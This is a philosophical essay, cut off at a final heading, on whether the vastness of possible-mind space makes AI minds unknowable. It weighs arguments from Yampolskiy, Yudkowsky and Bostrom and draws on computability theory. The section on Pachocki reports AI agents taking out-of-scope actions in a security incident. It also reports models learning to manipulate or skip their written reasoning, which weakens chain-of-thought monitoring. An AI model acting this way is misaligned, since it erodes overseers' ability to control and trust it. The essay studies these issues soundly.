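# Does the infinity of possible minds make any one mind unknowable?

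## The argument from infinitely many possible minds

Mind space is the set of all possible minds. It includes the minds of people and animals, minds that evolution could have produced but didn't, and the mind of every artificial intelligence (AI) that could be built. By the usual way of counting, the set is infinite. Some writers infer from its size that humans cannot understand any particular AI mind. The same reasoning would also imply that no mind can understand any other, since each is one of infinitely many.

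### From Sloman's phrase to Yudkowsky's dot

Aaron Sloman, a British philosopher, gave the subject its usual name in a 1984 paper, "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy writes in *The Universe of Minds* (2014) that Sloman wanted to survey what different minds can do and then explain the findings in terms of virtual machines, meaning machines that exist as running software. Sloman sorted minds by features such as whether they work serially or in parallel, whether they can model other minds, and whether they can put off a goal. He saw many discontinuities in the space, so he considered it neither a continuum nor a simple split between things with minds and things without.

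The phrase is still in use. Murray Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, applies it to biological, extraterrestrial and artificial minds. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), Shanahan places chatbots, considered as possible conscious beings, at the edge of a "void of inscrutability". The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, looks for minds in plants and bacteria as well as machines.

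Sloman drew no sceptical conclusion from this. In lecture slides titled *Can we design a mind?*, Sloman (2002) argued against the view that natural minds are "inherently unintelligible", a random tangle of mechanisms that happen to work. Sloman held that the space of designs has "an intelligible structure", whose features limited what evolution could produce. A biologist can begin to understand a complicated animal mind by seeing where it fits in that space. The phrase therefore began as an aid to understanding minds, though it also appears in arguments that nobody can understand them.

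Treating minds as programs gave the space of possible minds a definite size. A program is a finite list of instructions that a computer can carry out, such as "read a number, add one, print the result". A computer stores it as a string of 0s and 1s, and any such string can be read as a whole number. For example, 1101 is thirteen. Yampolskiy reasons that if materialism is true, accurate software simulations of human and animal minds are possible, so minds of every origin belong in one class with programs. Mind space is then the set of programs that would behave intelligently if run with a suitable body, real or simulated. Each mind has its own number, and Yampolskiy argues that the set is countably infinite, meaning that it has no end but a numbered list could reach every member. The even numbers are countably infinite because the list 2, 4, 6 and so on eventually reaches each of them, while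 the decimals between 0 and 1 are not, because every list of them misses some.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, supplied the best-known picture of the space of possible minds. In a 2008 passage that Yampolskiy quotes, "a tiny little circle contains all humans", a slightly larger one contains all biological life, and the rest of a huge map is minds in general. The map lies within a still larger space of optimization processes, which includes natural selection, a process that builds complex machinery without having a mind. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an entry in a reference work on AI to which Yudkowsky contributed, represents humanity as a single dot and estimates the number of possible designs. If designing a mind involves at least a billion yes-or-no choices, there are at least 2 to the power of 1,000,000,000 designs. That number has about 301 million digits, but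 it is finite. The picture of the dot is persuasive because mind space is vast, and it would be just as persuasive if mind space turned out to be finite.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes human minds as "a small and fairly tight cluster" within the space of possible minds. He argues that the political thinker Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem about as different as two people can be because we judge by a scale fitted to the human range. In his view, the two are close neighbours among all logically possible minds, and their brains would be hard to tell apart side by side. He limits this claim of near-identity to "neural architecture, at least", and concedes in a footnote that differences which look small can matter a great deal to function. How near two minds are therefore depends on what one measures, and describing human minds as a cluster does not specify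 a measure.

### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Infinitely many minds are possible.
2. Human minds are a tiny part of them.
3. So a given AI mind is probably far from any human mind.
4. So we cannot know it.

Yampolskiy takes this argument furthest. He asserts the infinity and the tininess outright, and he expects the study of mind space to bring out the "inhumanity of most possible minds". He also concludes that a human mind can never fully understand certain other minds, because they have far more possible states than it has. But the "probably" in premise 3 requires a probability, which Yampolskiy does not supply. He lists the "probabilistic distribution of minds" as a topic that a future science of minds should investigate.

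A tiny part of the possibilities can hold most of the probability, which is easy to miss because "a tiny part" sounds as if it already means "improbable". A probability measure is a rule that gives each set of possibilities a probability, with the whole adding up to one. For example, a measure could give the number 1 a probability of 1/2, the number 2 a probability of 1/4, the number 3 a probability of 1/8, and so on without end. The first ten numbers, a vanishing part of the whole numbers by count, would then share 1,023/1,024 of the probability, or about 99.9%. Anyone who says that an AI is probably far from us therefore has to say which measure they are using and why. If they hold that measure before any observation of the mind in question, it is their prior.

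One candidate for such a rule gives more weight to minds with short descriptions. A thing's description length, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A one followed by thirteen zeros has a short description, while ten thousand random digits usually can't be described in much less than the about 33,000 bits needed to write them out. Yampolskiy, who uses similar examples, proposes applying this measure to minds and notes that no general method can compute it.

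Yudkowsky uses the size of the space differently, as a warning against generalising about all AIs. According to Arbital, a claim that every possible mind has some property has 2 to the power of a billion chances to be false, while a claim that at least one mind has it has as many chances to be true. For most questions about what "AI" will do, the answer may be "It depends on the exact mind design of the AI." This advice to look at the design would make little sense if looking could not help. The warning also counts against premise 4 in its broadest form, because "no AI mind is knowable to us" is itself a claim about every AI mind. Arbital does allow for claims about what most designs have in common.

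Bostrom accepts that human minds are a small cluster and goes part of the way towards premise 3. He argues that an AI could have motives less like ours than a space alien's, because the alien at least evolved and would probably care about food, injury or offspring, whereas an AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. This rests on his orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. But he writes that it does not follow that nobody can predict what particular agents will do, and he names three routes to prediction.

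Design competence is the most direct of the three routes. If the designers of an AI can give it a stable goal, anyone who knows what they want can predict, before the system exists, that it will pursue that goal. The second route is inheritance. An AI copied from a particular human brain may keep that person's motives, though Bostrom warns that the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. The third route, through convergent instrumental reasons, requires the least knowledge of the individual mind. Agents with many different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, so an observer can predict part of what they do while knowing almost nothing about their final goals. Bostrom expects this to work better for more intelligent agents, which are more likely to notice the reasons they have. Each route depends on conditions that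 may not hold, and all three may fail in a given case, but they would fail because of facts about that AI or its makers, regardless of how many other minds might have existed.

Popular versions tend not to separate the argument's steps. An essay in the online magazine Mindplex moves within two sentences from the "astonishing vastness" of the space to minds that "vary in unfathomable ways". *Singin’ the Android Blues*, in First Things, summarizes Yudkowsky's map and then immediately calls it "naive" to think we could reliably predict where in the space an AI will end up. The essay then gives a better reason, also from Yudkowsky. More than one model can fit the same training data, so a network that learned to pick out smiling human faces may have learned something its trainers did not intend. This would be a concern even if the space of minds were small.

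Other writers accept that the space of possible minds is vast but reject premise 3. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope expects actual AI systems to fill only a small part of the space, partly because they learn mostly from human writing. A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) had made a similar argument, that giving AI more of the most freely available kind of data would make it less alien. The size of the space doesn't settle whether they are right, because their claim is about the effects of training.

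### What might follow, and what "know" might mean

The claim that minds are unknowable can mean at least four different things: that some possible mind is unknowable to us, that most possible minds are, that this particular AI is, or that every mind is unknowable to every other. A single example would establish the first. The second requires a way of weighing possible minds, and the third requires information about how this AI came to exist.

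About 10 to the power of 143 different 100-character messages can be typed with 26 letters and a space, and nearly all of them are gibberish. But the next postcard to arrive will very likely make sense, because people do not write postcards by picking characters at random. Likewise, even if Yampolskiy is right that most possible minds are inhuman, we still would not know what to expect of the next system a laboratory releases.

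The claim about every pair of minds also covers pairs of humans, and premise 2 counts against it there. If human minds form a tight cluster, each of us has billions of close neighbours, so humans are not separated by the distance that was supposed to make an AI unknowable.

"Know" also has more than one meaning. The sense that fails soonest is exact prediction, which means saying which specific action a mind will take. Coarse prediction means saying what outcome, tendency or error rate it will show, without the specific actions. The builders of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict each move it would make, but they could predict that it would try to win. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019), which gives this example, defines unknowability as the inability to predict "precisely and consistently" the specific actions of an intelligent system. Yampolskiy separates this from being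 unexplainable or incomprehensible, and allows that statistical prediction can do better than chance. He also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld showing that some physical processes can be predicted at a coarser grain even though there is no shortcut to predicting their detailed course. So an AI could be unknowable in Yampolskiy's sense while its users could still forecast its error rate. His argument for this kind of unknowability rests on the AI being smarter than the person predicting it, so it would apply equally if only two minds were possible.

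Knowing how a mind works is a different kind of knowledge. Sloman compares it to understanding a clock, which means knowing where the energy comes from, how it reaches the hands, and what regulates the flow. For a system that processes information, one must also know how its parts relate to one another and to its surroundings. A person can have this kind of knowledge without being able to predict the system, or the reverse. The programmers of a chess engine can know every line of its code and still not foresee its next move, while dog owners predict their dogs fairly well without knowing any neuroscience.

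Another difficulty is translation, which means stating in human concepts what another mind's representation stands for. A representation is a pattern of activity inside a system. It tracks something, and the system uses it in its computation. For example, a language model might have a pattern that appears whenever the text is in French and makes French words more likely to come next. Its translation would be "the text is in French". Translation was hardly a problem in older, symbolic AI because the engineers devised the representations themselves, a criticism Shanahan recalls from the time. Neural networks learn their representations and spread them over many units. Some may have no short human name, though the philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that the idea of a wholly untranslatable scheme of concepts makes sense.

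Last, one might want to know what it is like to be the other mind, as Thomas Nagel asked about bats. Someone could predict a bat's flight and explain its sonar without getting any closer to knowing what it is like to be a bat.

Writers switch between these senses, sometimes within a single work. In the 2014 paper, Yampolskiy says that a human could not "fully" understand a mind with many more states than the human's own. A few pages later, he says that a mind can understand another's function if it can predict the other's output with high accuracy. By this standard, a mind with an enormous number of states could be quite easy to understand, provided its behaviour is regular.

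### Pachocki's argument from how AI is made

In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, makes an argument that sounds like the one above but does not involve counting possible minds. It starts from the claim that AI is "grown more than designed": developers repeat a simple optimization step many times with a huge amount of computing power, and this produces a very complex system.

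For today's language models, this growth has two main stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict a large body of mostly human text, for instance to continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour, for instance by rewarding it when it solves a mathematics problem. The developers choose the data and the rewards, but they do not write the resulting mechanism. Pachocki says that researchers can find small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists do in brains, but that no description people can fully understand captures how it works as a whole. Large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

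Pachocki's main worry is generalization, or how a system behaves in situations unlike those it met in training. He argues that because machine intelligence comes from a different process than ours, nobody can assume it extends human principles to new cases as a human would. He cites a security incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. The agents kept to a limit against manipulating people but took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. No satisfactory theory predicts such behavior, and he thinks researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

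OpenAI has therefore relied on monitoring the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works toward an answer. It hoped that a model rewarded only for its results would have no direct incentive to hide anything in its reasoning. Pachocki reports that this monitoring is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down. He calls for voluntary slowdowns until developers share safety standards, and for international coordination.

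All of this concerns mechanism, and coarse prediction in unfamiliar situations. Its truth doesn't depend on how many minds are possible. It is also a claim about the current state of a science. *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (roughly, "We must not let Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes scare us"), a 2026 Chinese commentary from 虎嗅网, criticizes Pachocki for passing off a gap in current knowledge as something unknowable in principle. The distinction is a good one, but the criticism doesn't fit Pachocki, who calls the difficulties with monitoring "not necessarily insurmountable" and describes research meant to overcome them.

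His essay does supply the kind of reason that premise 3 lacks, one based on the systems people actually build. The strongest version of the argument from possible minds probably relies on this reason. Because the space of possible minds is wide, logic doesn't require an AI to resemble us, and a training process that nobody fully understands may not make it resemble us either. But studying training can also help people predict what AI systems will be like. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *The space of minds*, agrees that animal intelligence is only a point, or a little cloud, in a large space. He then traces the differences to particular pressures. Language models learn mostly by imitating human text, reinforcement learning pushes them to guess what task will earn a reward, and selection by user approval makes them flatter people. Karpathy expects people who understand these pressures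 well to predict features of future systems better than people who still think of AI as a kind of animal.

The natural way to check the argument is to take its steps in the order in which they depend on one another. The proofs that there are infinitely many possible minds come first, because the other steps depend on what they establish. Next comes the choice of probabilities for those minds, since "probably far from us" has no definite meaning without one. The third step is to ask whether training narrows the range of minds, and by how much. Comparing separately trained systems can help show this, as can studying the pressures that lead different minds to the same solutions. After that come the questions of how well people can predict an actual system and whether its concepts can be translated into human terms. The claim that every mind is closed to every other comes last, along with the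 case of two minds that each try to predict what the other will do.

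## Check what the proofs of infinity establish

Yampolskiy proves that there are infinitely many minds by making small changes to one of them. Suppose a mind has a favourite number, N. Copying the mind and replacing N with N + 1 gives a second mind, because he counts two minds as different if they differ in even one fact. This change can be repeated without end. Each mind is a program and so corresponds to a different whole number, which makes the collection countably infinite.

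The proof works, but the minds in this collection differ only in their favourite number. They know the same history, keep the same promises and make the same mistakes at chess. Anyone who knew one of them well could get to know any other by asking for its favourite number, so every mind in the collection is knowable even though the collection is infinite. The collection is also infinite only if memory is unlimited. A mind with 64 bits for storing its favourite number has about 18 quintillion variants.

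Yampolskiy counts minds in a way that makes it easy to reach infinity. He treats a person who is drunk, starving or under severe stress as effectively a different mind, and he notes that, taken to the extreme, learning anything at all makes a person a new one. By that count, a woman becomes dozens of different minds while reading the morning newspaper, yet her husband still knows her after each change. If such small changes are enough to make a different mind, then an AI's mind being different from ours is very little evidence about whether we can know it.

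His other proof adds a pause after every step of a mind's computation. One version pauses for 1 nanosecond, the next for 2, and so on. We can tell which version we are talking to by timing its answer. Suppose an answer takes a billion steps, and each step takes 1 nanosecond without the pause. The original mind answers after one second, and the version with a pause of k nanoseconds answers after 1 + k seconds, so if the answer arrives after eight seconds, the pause is 7 nanoseconds. Every version gives the same answer. Some versions pause for 32 years at each step, and no human could wait for them to finish a sentence, but anyone who had talked to the original would know what they were going to say.

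Yampolskiy adds that one could also keep giving a mind more sensors or limbs. Minds in that family might differ more, but the proof would work equally well if every extra sensor were another thermometer. *Taxonomies of Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2023) justifiably lists "infinite scope" among the established properties of the space of possible minds, but we can't infer from it how much minds differ.

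### More states than a human mind

In the 2014 paper, Yampolskiy also argues from the infinity of minds that there are some no human can ever fully understand. He uses the pigeonhole principle: if 101 letters go into 100 pigeonholes, at least two letters must share a hole. A human mind has a finite number of possible states. Since there are infinitely many minds, some have far more states than that. If understanding a mind requires a separate mental state for each of its states, a human who tries to understand one of these larger minds will have to lump some of its states together.

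As he words it, this is a claim that such minds exist. It can be strengthened to say that all but finitely many designs have more states than a human mind, since only finitely many have the same number or fewer. But this is still a count of designs, and a finite number of them can have nearly all the probability, as the first ten whole numbers did. Showing that a typical AI is too big for us would require knowing which minds are likely, and the pigeonhole principle can't tell us that.

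The number of states is also a poor guide to how hard something is to understand. Take a counter that starts at zero, adds one every second, and goes back to zero after reaching 10^100 − 1. It has more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, yet the previous sentence describes it completely. Anyone can predict that it will be 3,600 further on in an hour, and an engineer could build it from 333 on-off switches. Conversely, a small machine can do complicated things. Yampolskiy mentions a universal machine that needs only 22 instructions to imitate any computer program. Whether a person can understand a system depends much more on whether its behaviour follows a pattern they can describe than on how many states it has.

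Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the pigeonhole argument and adds one about compression. He reasons that a useful explanation of a decision has to be shorter than the whole model that made it, so explaining is a kind of compression, and some strings can't be compressed. There are 2^N strings of N bits and only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten them all. This result does cover typical cases, since fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more. But "typical" here refers to strings produced by tossing a coin for each bit. Nobody makes an AI that way, so we would have to measure how far a trained network can be compressed.

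He gives the example of a bank's neural network that weighs a hundred facts about each loan applicant. An explanation that lists only the two most important facts is inaccurate, because the other 98 also counted, and a complete explanation is just a copy of the network. This is a fair objection to the usual short explanations, but a short statement can be exactly true without explaining the whole decision. For example, the bank can check the statement "With £2,000 more income, this applicant would have been approved" by running the network again.

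These arguments establish only that a person can't hold a whole model in mind. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) cites an estimate by Zheng and Meister that people performing a task handle about 10 bits of relevant information a second, whether they are typing, moving or remembering. If each parameter takes up 16 bits, going through them all at that speed would take about 51,000 years. The estimate concerns choices, such as which key to press next, so it is only a rough guide to reading, but no plausible correction would bring the figure within a lifetime. Human working memory is also limited, to perhaps five to seven items at once according to Wolfram in *What If We Had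 Bigger Brains?*.

So nobody will ever know a large model by knowing all of its parameters. By the same standard, nobody knows their own sister, whose brain has perhaps 100 trillion connections, a hundred times as many as the model has parameters. People do know their sisters in the ordinary sense, partly because they can use their own minds as a model of hers, but that shortcut may fail with an AI. Nobody has a one-line description of what a trained network does, as they do for a counter. The pigeonhole principle doesn't settle whether there are shorter descriptions that are good enough for particular purposes, because that depends on the actual networks.

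### No single method for every program

Some infinite families of minds have members that really do differ. One could give each copy of a mind a different program, instead of a different favourite number, and have it do whatever that program does. The copies would then vary as much as programs do, and what anyone could know about them would depend on what can be known about programs. The best-known limit on that knowledge is Rice's theorem, from 1953.

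By Rice's theorem, no single method can correctly answer a question such as "Does this program ever print the letter X?" for every program. The theorem covers every yes-or-no question about what a program computes, except those with the same answer for every program. It doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as how long it is.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's halting problem, the problem of telling whether a program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a method that always answered correctly. Then a programmer could write a program that applies the method to its own code, runs forever if the answer is "it stops", and stops if the answer is "it runs forever". The method would be wrong about this program, so no such method exists. Now suppose someone had a method for telling whether a program ever prints X. To find out whether some program M stops, they could write a new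 program that runs M with its output hidden and then prints X. The new program prints X exactly when M stops, so this method would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Similar constructions work for the other questions.

The theorem therefore rules out one method that works for everything. It leaves open what anyone can find out about a given program, such as this one:

1. Print the letter A.
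2. Go back to line 1.

Anyone who has read this program knows that it never stops and never prints X, although no method can settle either question for all programs. Establishing these facts requires looking at how the program works, because however long it ran, the next letter might still be an X.

For some individual programs, it is much harder to tell whether they ever stop. A short program can search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. To know whether it ever stops, we would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians tried to do for more than 250 years without success. And for any consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and that a computer could list, there is some program that never stops, though nobody can prove this from those axioms. So individual programs can pose a problem like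 the one in the theorem, and a mind could contain such a program. But someone would have to show that a given AI does, and that the question people want to ask about the AI depends on that program.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a 2026 paper, argues from the work of Kurt Gödel and Turing that any AI powerful enough for general intelligence will behave unpredictably. But an ordinary laptop with unlimited memory would be powerful enough in the same sense. It could run some programs whose behaviour no general method can predict, but accountants still rely on its spreadsheets. A system that can do something undecidable need not be doing it now, or often.

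Yampolskiy proposes to list every mind by taking the whole numbers one at a time, testing whether each one encodes a mind, and keeping those that do. He observes that the test runs into Rice's theorem, which he describes as being about "random programs", and he suggests a time limit on the test as a way around it. But the theorem is about all programs, and random ones can be surprisingly easy to analyze. In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) studied a common model of computation, a Turing machine whose head reads and writes symbols along a tape with a left-hand end. They proved that one fast method settles the halting problem for nearly all such programs, with the share approaching 100% as the programs get larger.

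The proof depends on the tape having an end. A large random program keeps entering instructions it has not used before, so its head moves left and right as if at random until it falls off the end of the tape. Almost all random programs crash this way. The proof fails if the tape is endless in both directions, and the authors could then guarantee an answer only for a smaller share of programs, such as the 13.5% or so that contain no instruction to halt. They were unhappy that the result depends on such a detail. The result shows that "undecidable" doesn't mean "usually unpredictable", but it gives no reason to think that minds are easy to predict, since a program that falls off its tape isn't a mind. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) describes other sets whose undecidability is confined to a small part, and notes that the halting problem is decidable in every case for Turing machines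 with only two states and two symbols.

One proposal for AI safety also restricts the class of programs. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no method can check whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, meaning that all its outputs would satisfy a program they call the judge. They propose that engineers instead start from a finite set of components proved to have the property they want, and combine them only by operations proved to preserve it. Engineers could build infinitely many systems this way, all guaranteed to have that property.

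The property they care about most is halting. An ordinary neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations. Alignment is decidable for such a network. If its input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and one can in principle run the network on all of them and check each output with the judge. This is infeasible in practice, since even 300 bits, or about 38 characters of text, allow about 2 × 10^90 inputs. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge while the system is in use and replacing any output it rejects with a harmless default. The system then satisfies the judge by construction, but it is hard to write a judge that captures what people want.

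Loops can undo the guarantee. A chatbot writes one piece of a word at a time until it produces an end marker, and nothing ensures that it ever will, so developers cap the length. Putting the chatbot inside an agent, which calls it repeatedly while working on a task, adds another loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They report no experiments, and they say that a system that always halts can still be misaligned. Their approach replaces a question that no method can answer in general with one that can be answered but takes a great deal of computation, and they suggest some ways to reduce that computation.

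### When the only way to find out is to run it

Computational irreducibility, an idea from the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, also concerns how much computation a prediction takes. A process is computationally irreducible if the only general way to learn what it will do is to carry out its steps one by one. The counter above is reducible, since anyone can calculate its state an hour or a century from now without going through the steps in between. Yampolskiy cites irreducibility, along with Rice's theorem, to support his view that AI is unpredictable.

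Even the strongest form of irreducibility only makes prediction slow. If a developer has a copy of an AI and knows what input it will receive, running the copy shows what the AI will do, apart from any randomness. In practice nobody knows all the inputs in advance, so people want shortcuts, and it is useful to ask whether an irreducible process allows any.

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for shortcuts in cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. A cell's next value depends on its present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight patterns, and a rule assigns a new value to each pattern, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. For each rule, they grouped the cells into blocks, discarded some of the detail inside each block, and searched for a rule that the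 blocks would follow exactly. They found one for 240 of the 256 rules.

Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and gave a block the value 1 only if all three of its cells were 1. The blocks follow rule 128, a very simple rule in which a block stays 1 only if both its neighbours are also 1. A run of 1s therefore loses a block from each end at every step, so nine in a row become seven, then five, three, one and none. Each step for the blocks is three steps for the cells, so we can be certain that a solid stretch of 27 cells with the value 1 will be gone after 15 steps, even if we can't predict any of the cells around it.

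Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible, though. According to the paper, the only one of the 256 rules known to be irreducible was rule 110, which can imitate any computer. Rule 110 also has a predictable version, but it shows only that the pattern 01010 can be present at the start and never appears again. This is an accurate long-range forecast of an irreducible process, but it is of little use. Every attempt failed for another 16 rules, either because the computers were too slow or for some deeper reason. The paper does describe an irreducible system with a more useful forecast, which runs rules 110 and 128 side by side as a single automaton. The forecast covers only the part that follows rule 128.

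Wolfram goes further and holds that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", features that let us work out some of its behavior without simulating every step. In his view, brains survive by finding such pockets in the world, and science progresses by finding more. He may well be right, but the pockets could all be like the missing 01010. We would have to study an AI to learn whether its error rate, or its willingness to deceive people, lies in one of them.

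### More properties than descriptions

A newer argument concerns what might be happening inside a single network. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether language models might use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. They make their case partly by comparing two infinities.

At a given point in its computation, a network has an internal state, which is a list of numbers z = (z₁, …, zₘ). Z is the set of all possible states. A property, such as "the model is representing Paris", corresponds to the subset of Z containing the states it is true of. The set of all properties is then the set of all subsets of Z, written P(Z).

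People describe properties in words, formulas or computer code, always with finite strings of symbols. Such strings can be put in a numbered list, shortest first, so the set D of properties that have a finite description is at most countably infinite. P(Z) is larger than that if Z is infinite, as it is when activations can take any value on a continuous scale. In symbols:

|D| ≤ |ℕ| < |P(Z)|

Here ℕ is the set of whole numbers and the bars stand for the size of a set. The second step comes from Georg Cantor, who showed that a set always has more subsets than members. If somebody claims to have a numbered list of all the properties, we can pick out a numbered series of states and define a new property. State 1 has it exactly if state 1 lacks property 1, state 2 has it exactly if state 2 lacks property 2, and so on. The new property differs from every property on the list, so the list was incomplete.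 It follows that some properties of the network's states have no finite description.

Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so Z is in fact finite. If it has N states, there are 2^N properties. We can describe each property by listing the states that have it, but the list may be far too long for anyone to write down. Pierucci and colleagues say that in the finite case, the gap between infinities becomes a gap in complexity.

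We can learn little about minds from this, because it is also true of a very small device. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 states and therefore 2^1,024 properties, a number with 309 digits. There are about 10^143 possible 100-character messages, enough to describe fewer than one in 10^165 of those properties. Yet nobody would call the switches inscrutable, because nearly all of their properties are arbitrary collections of settings that have no bearing on what the switches do.

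Pierucci and colleagues make the same point about networks. They write that most ways of dividing up a network's states are not representations, because they track nothing that the network reliably uses. The representations in a trained network are a selection from P(Z), and whether any of them fall outside human concepts is "an empirical question". A trained network might use only properties that people can describe, however many others there are. Similarly, almost all decimals between 0 and 1 have no finite description, yet no engineer has ever needed one of these for a calculation. Pierucci and colleagues also propose ways of searching for representations without human counterparts, and such a search could show that these representations exist, which counting the possibilities cannot do.

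### Two to the power of a trillion

Yudkowsky's warning against generalising about all minds doesn't depend on infinity either. The Arbital version assumes a billion yes-or-no choices. The original, in his 2008 essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, allows a trillion bits, so a claim that all minds or no minds have some trait has about 2^(10^12) chances to fail, a number with some 301 billion digits. Yudkowsky adds that people who make such claims are usually just imagining what they would do in the mind's place.

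This is sound advice about the words "all" and "none", but a proof can establish a claim about all minds, however many minds it covers. For example, no program of a trillion bits or less solves the halting problem for every program. If minds are programs, that is true of every one of these minds.

More importantly, a claim about probability can be true despite an enormous number of exceptions. Suppose someone picks a design of exactly a trillion bits by tossing a coin for each bit, and predicts that the first 20 bits won't all be zero. The prediction fails for 2^(10^12 − 20) designs, a number with some 301 billion digits, but its probability of being right is 1,048,575 in 1,048,576, or about 99.9999%. Similarly, someone might say that the next AI from a certain laboratory will probably refuse to help build a bomb. Vast numbers of possible designs would help, but their existence doesn't make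 the forecast any worse.

MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds in General*, reposted the essay for discussion on the forum LessWrong. One commenter observed that the AIs a few tens of thousands of researchers are likely to produce in the near future are a finite set, though perhaps one scattered across a large region of the space of possible minds. Another responded to a doubt that anyone would ever build a machine that creates simulated people in order to torture them, given how small a part of the space such machines must occupy. This commenter argued that the odds have almost nothing to do with the machine's share of the space, because somebody might build one on purpose, or might aim at a friendly AI and narrowly miss.

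## Put probabilities on the possible minds

The person who doubted that anyone would build a torturing machine was reasoning from such machines' share of the space of possible minds. If 30 out of 100 marbles are red, the red share is 30%. For infinitely many minds, the same division gives infinity over infinity, which has no definite value. So a claim about "most possible minds" is incomplete until someone chooses a probability measure.

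### "Most" depends on the order of the list

In *Artificial Fun*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) conclude that most possible minds are more intelligent than human minds. They reason that minds are cognitive algorithms and that humans can perform only a limited number of these. If that number is finite, there are infinitely many algorithms we can't perform, but they need not be intelligent. For example, one might multiply numbers by guessing, waiting a century before each guess. Yampolskiy's favourite-number construction can turn one mind brighter than any human into infinitely many such minds, but it can do the same with a mind duller than any human. We can pair the bright minds with the dull ones one to one, so neither kind outnumbers the other.

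It is tempting to count along a numbered list of minds and see what fraction of them are bright. The whole numbers show why this doesn't settle the matter. In their usual order, half of them are even. But we can also list them with two even numbers for each odd one:

2, 4, 1, 6, 8, 3, 10, 12, 5, …

Every whole number still appears exactly once, but 200 of the first 300 entries are even, and the even share settles at two thirds as the list goes on. With 99 even numbers for each odd one, it would settle at 99%. The cosmologist Alan Guth gives a similar example in *Eternal inflation and its implications*, where the problem is to say what fraction of infinitely many universes have some property. Sometimes the fraction never settles, even in the usual order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *God's Lottery* gives the example of numbers with an odd number of digits, which make up 9% of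 the numbers below 100, 91% of those below 1,000, 9% of those below 10,000, and so on.

In the same way, a list with two dull minds for each bright one can include every mind, and two thirds of its entries will be dull. Yampolskiy's numbering of minds gives one order, but it depends on the programming language. Zenil (2021) notes in *A Computable Piece of Uncomputable Art whose Expansion May Explain the Universe* that every general-purpose way of listing programs reaches the same programs, but some reach the interesting ones much sooner. Without a measure, Ziesche and Yampolskiy's claim is neither true nor false.

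### No fair lottery among infinitely many minds

The most even-handed measure would give every mind the same probability p, as in a fair lottery. With infinitely many minds on a numbered list, the standard rules of probability make this impossible. The probabilities have to add up to 1, but they add up to 0 if p is 0, and any positive p takes the total past 1 after finitely many minds. If p is one in a billion, for example, the first two billion minds have a total probability of 2.

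The proof relies on countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of a numbered list of separate possibilities occurs is the sum of their probabilities, even if the list is infinite. The probabilist Bruno de Finetti gave up this rule, so he could give every ticket probability 0 and the whole lottery probability 1. Other theories give each ticket an infinitesimal probability, greater than zero but smaller than every positive fraction. In *Uniform probability in cosmology*, Wenmackers (2023) defends theories like these as consistent ways to describe an infinite fair lottery, but warns that probabilities on infinite sets still depend on a choice of order and cut-off.

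A lottery of this kind would be an absurd prior for AI. Only finitely many programs fit on any given computer, so their total probability would be zero or infinitesimal. Anyone who used this prior would have to be practically certain that the next AI will be too big for every data centre on Earth.

Finite collections avoid this problem, but the answer can still depend on what we count. In *most minds are irrational*, David Manheim considers agents that compare k items in pairs. There are k(k−1)/2 pairs, and so 2^(k(k−1)/2) possible sets of preferences. Only k × (k−1) × … × 1 of these put the items in a consistent order. The others contain cycles, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to milk, and milk to tea. With three items, 6 of the 8 sets are consistent, but with ten items only about one in ten million is. Manheim concedes that someone who counted only consistent orderings would find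 every agent rational, and says that we really want to know about likely or plausible agents.

### All programs of one length

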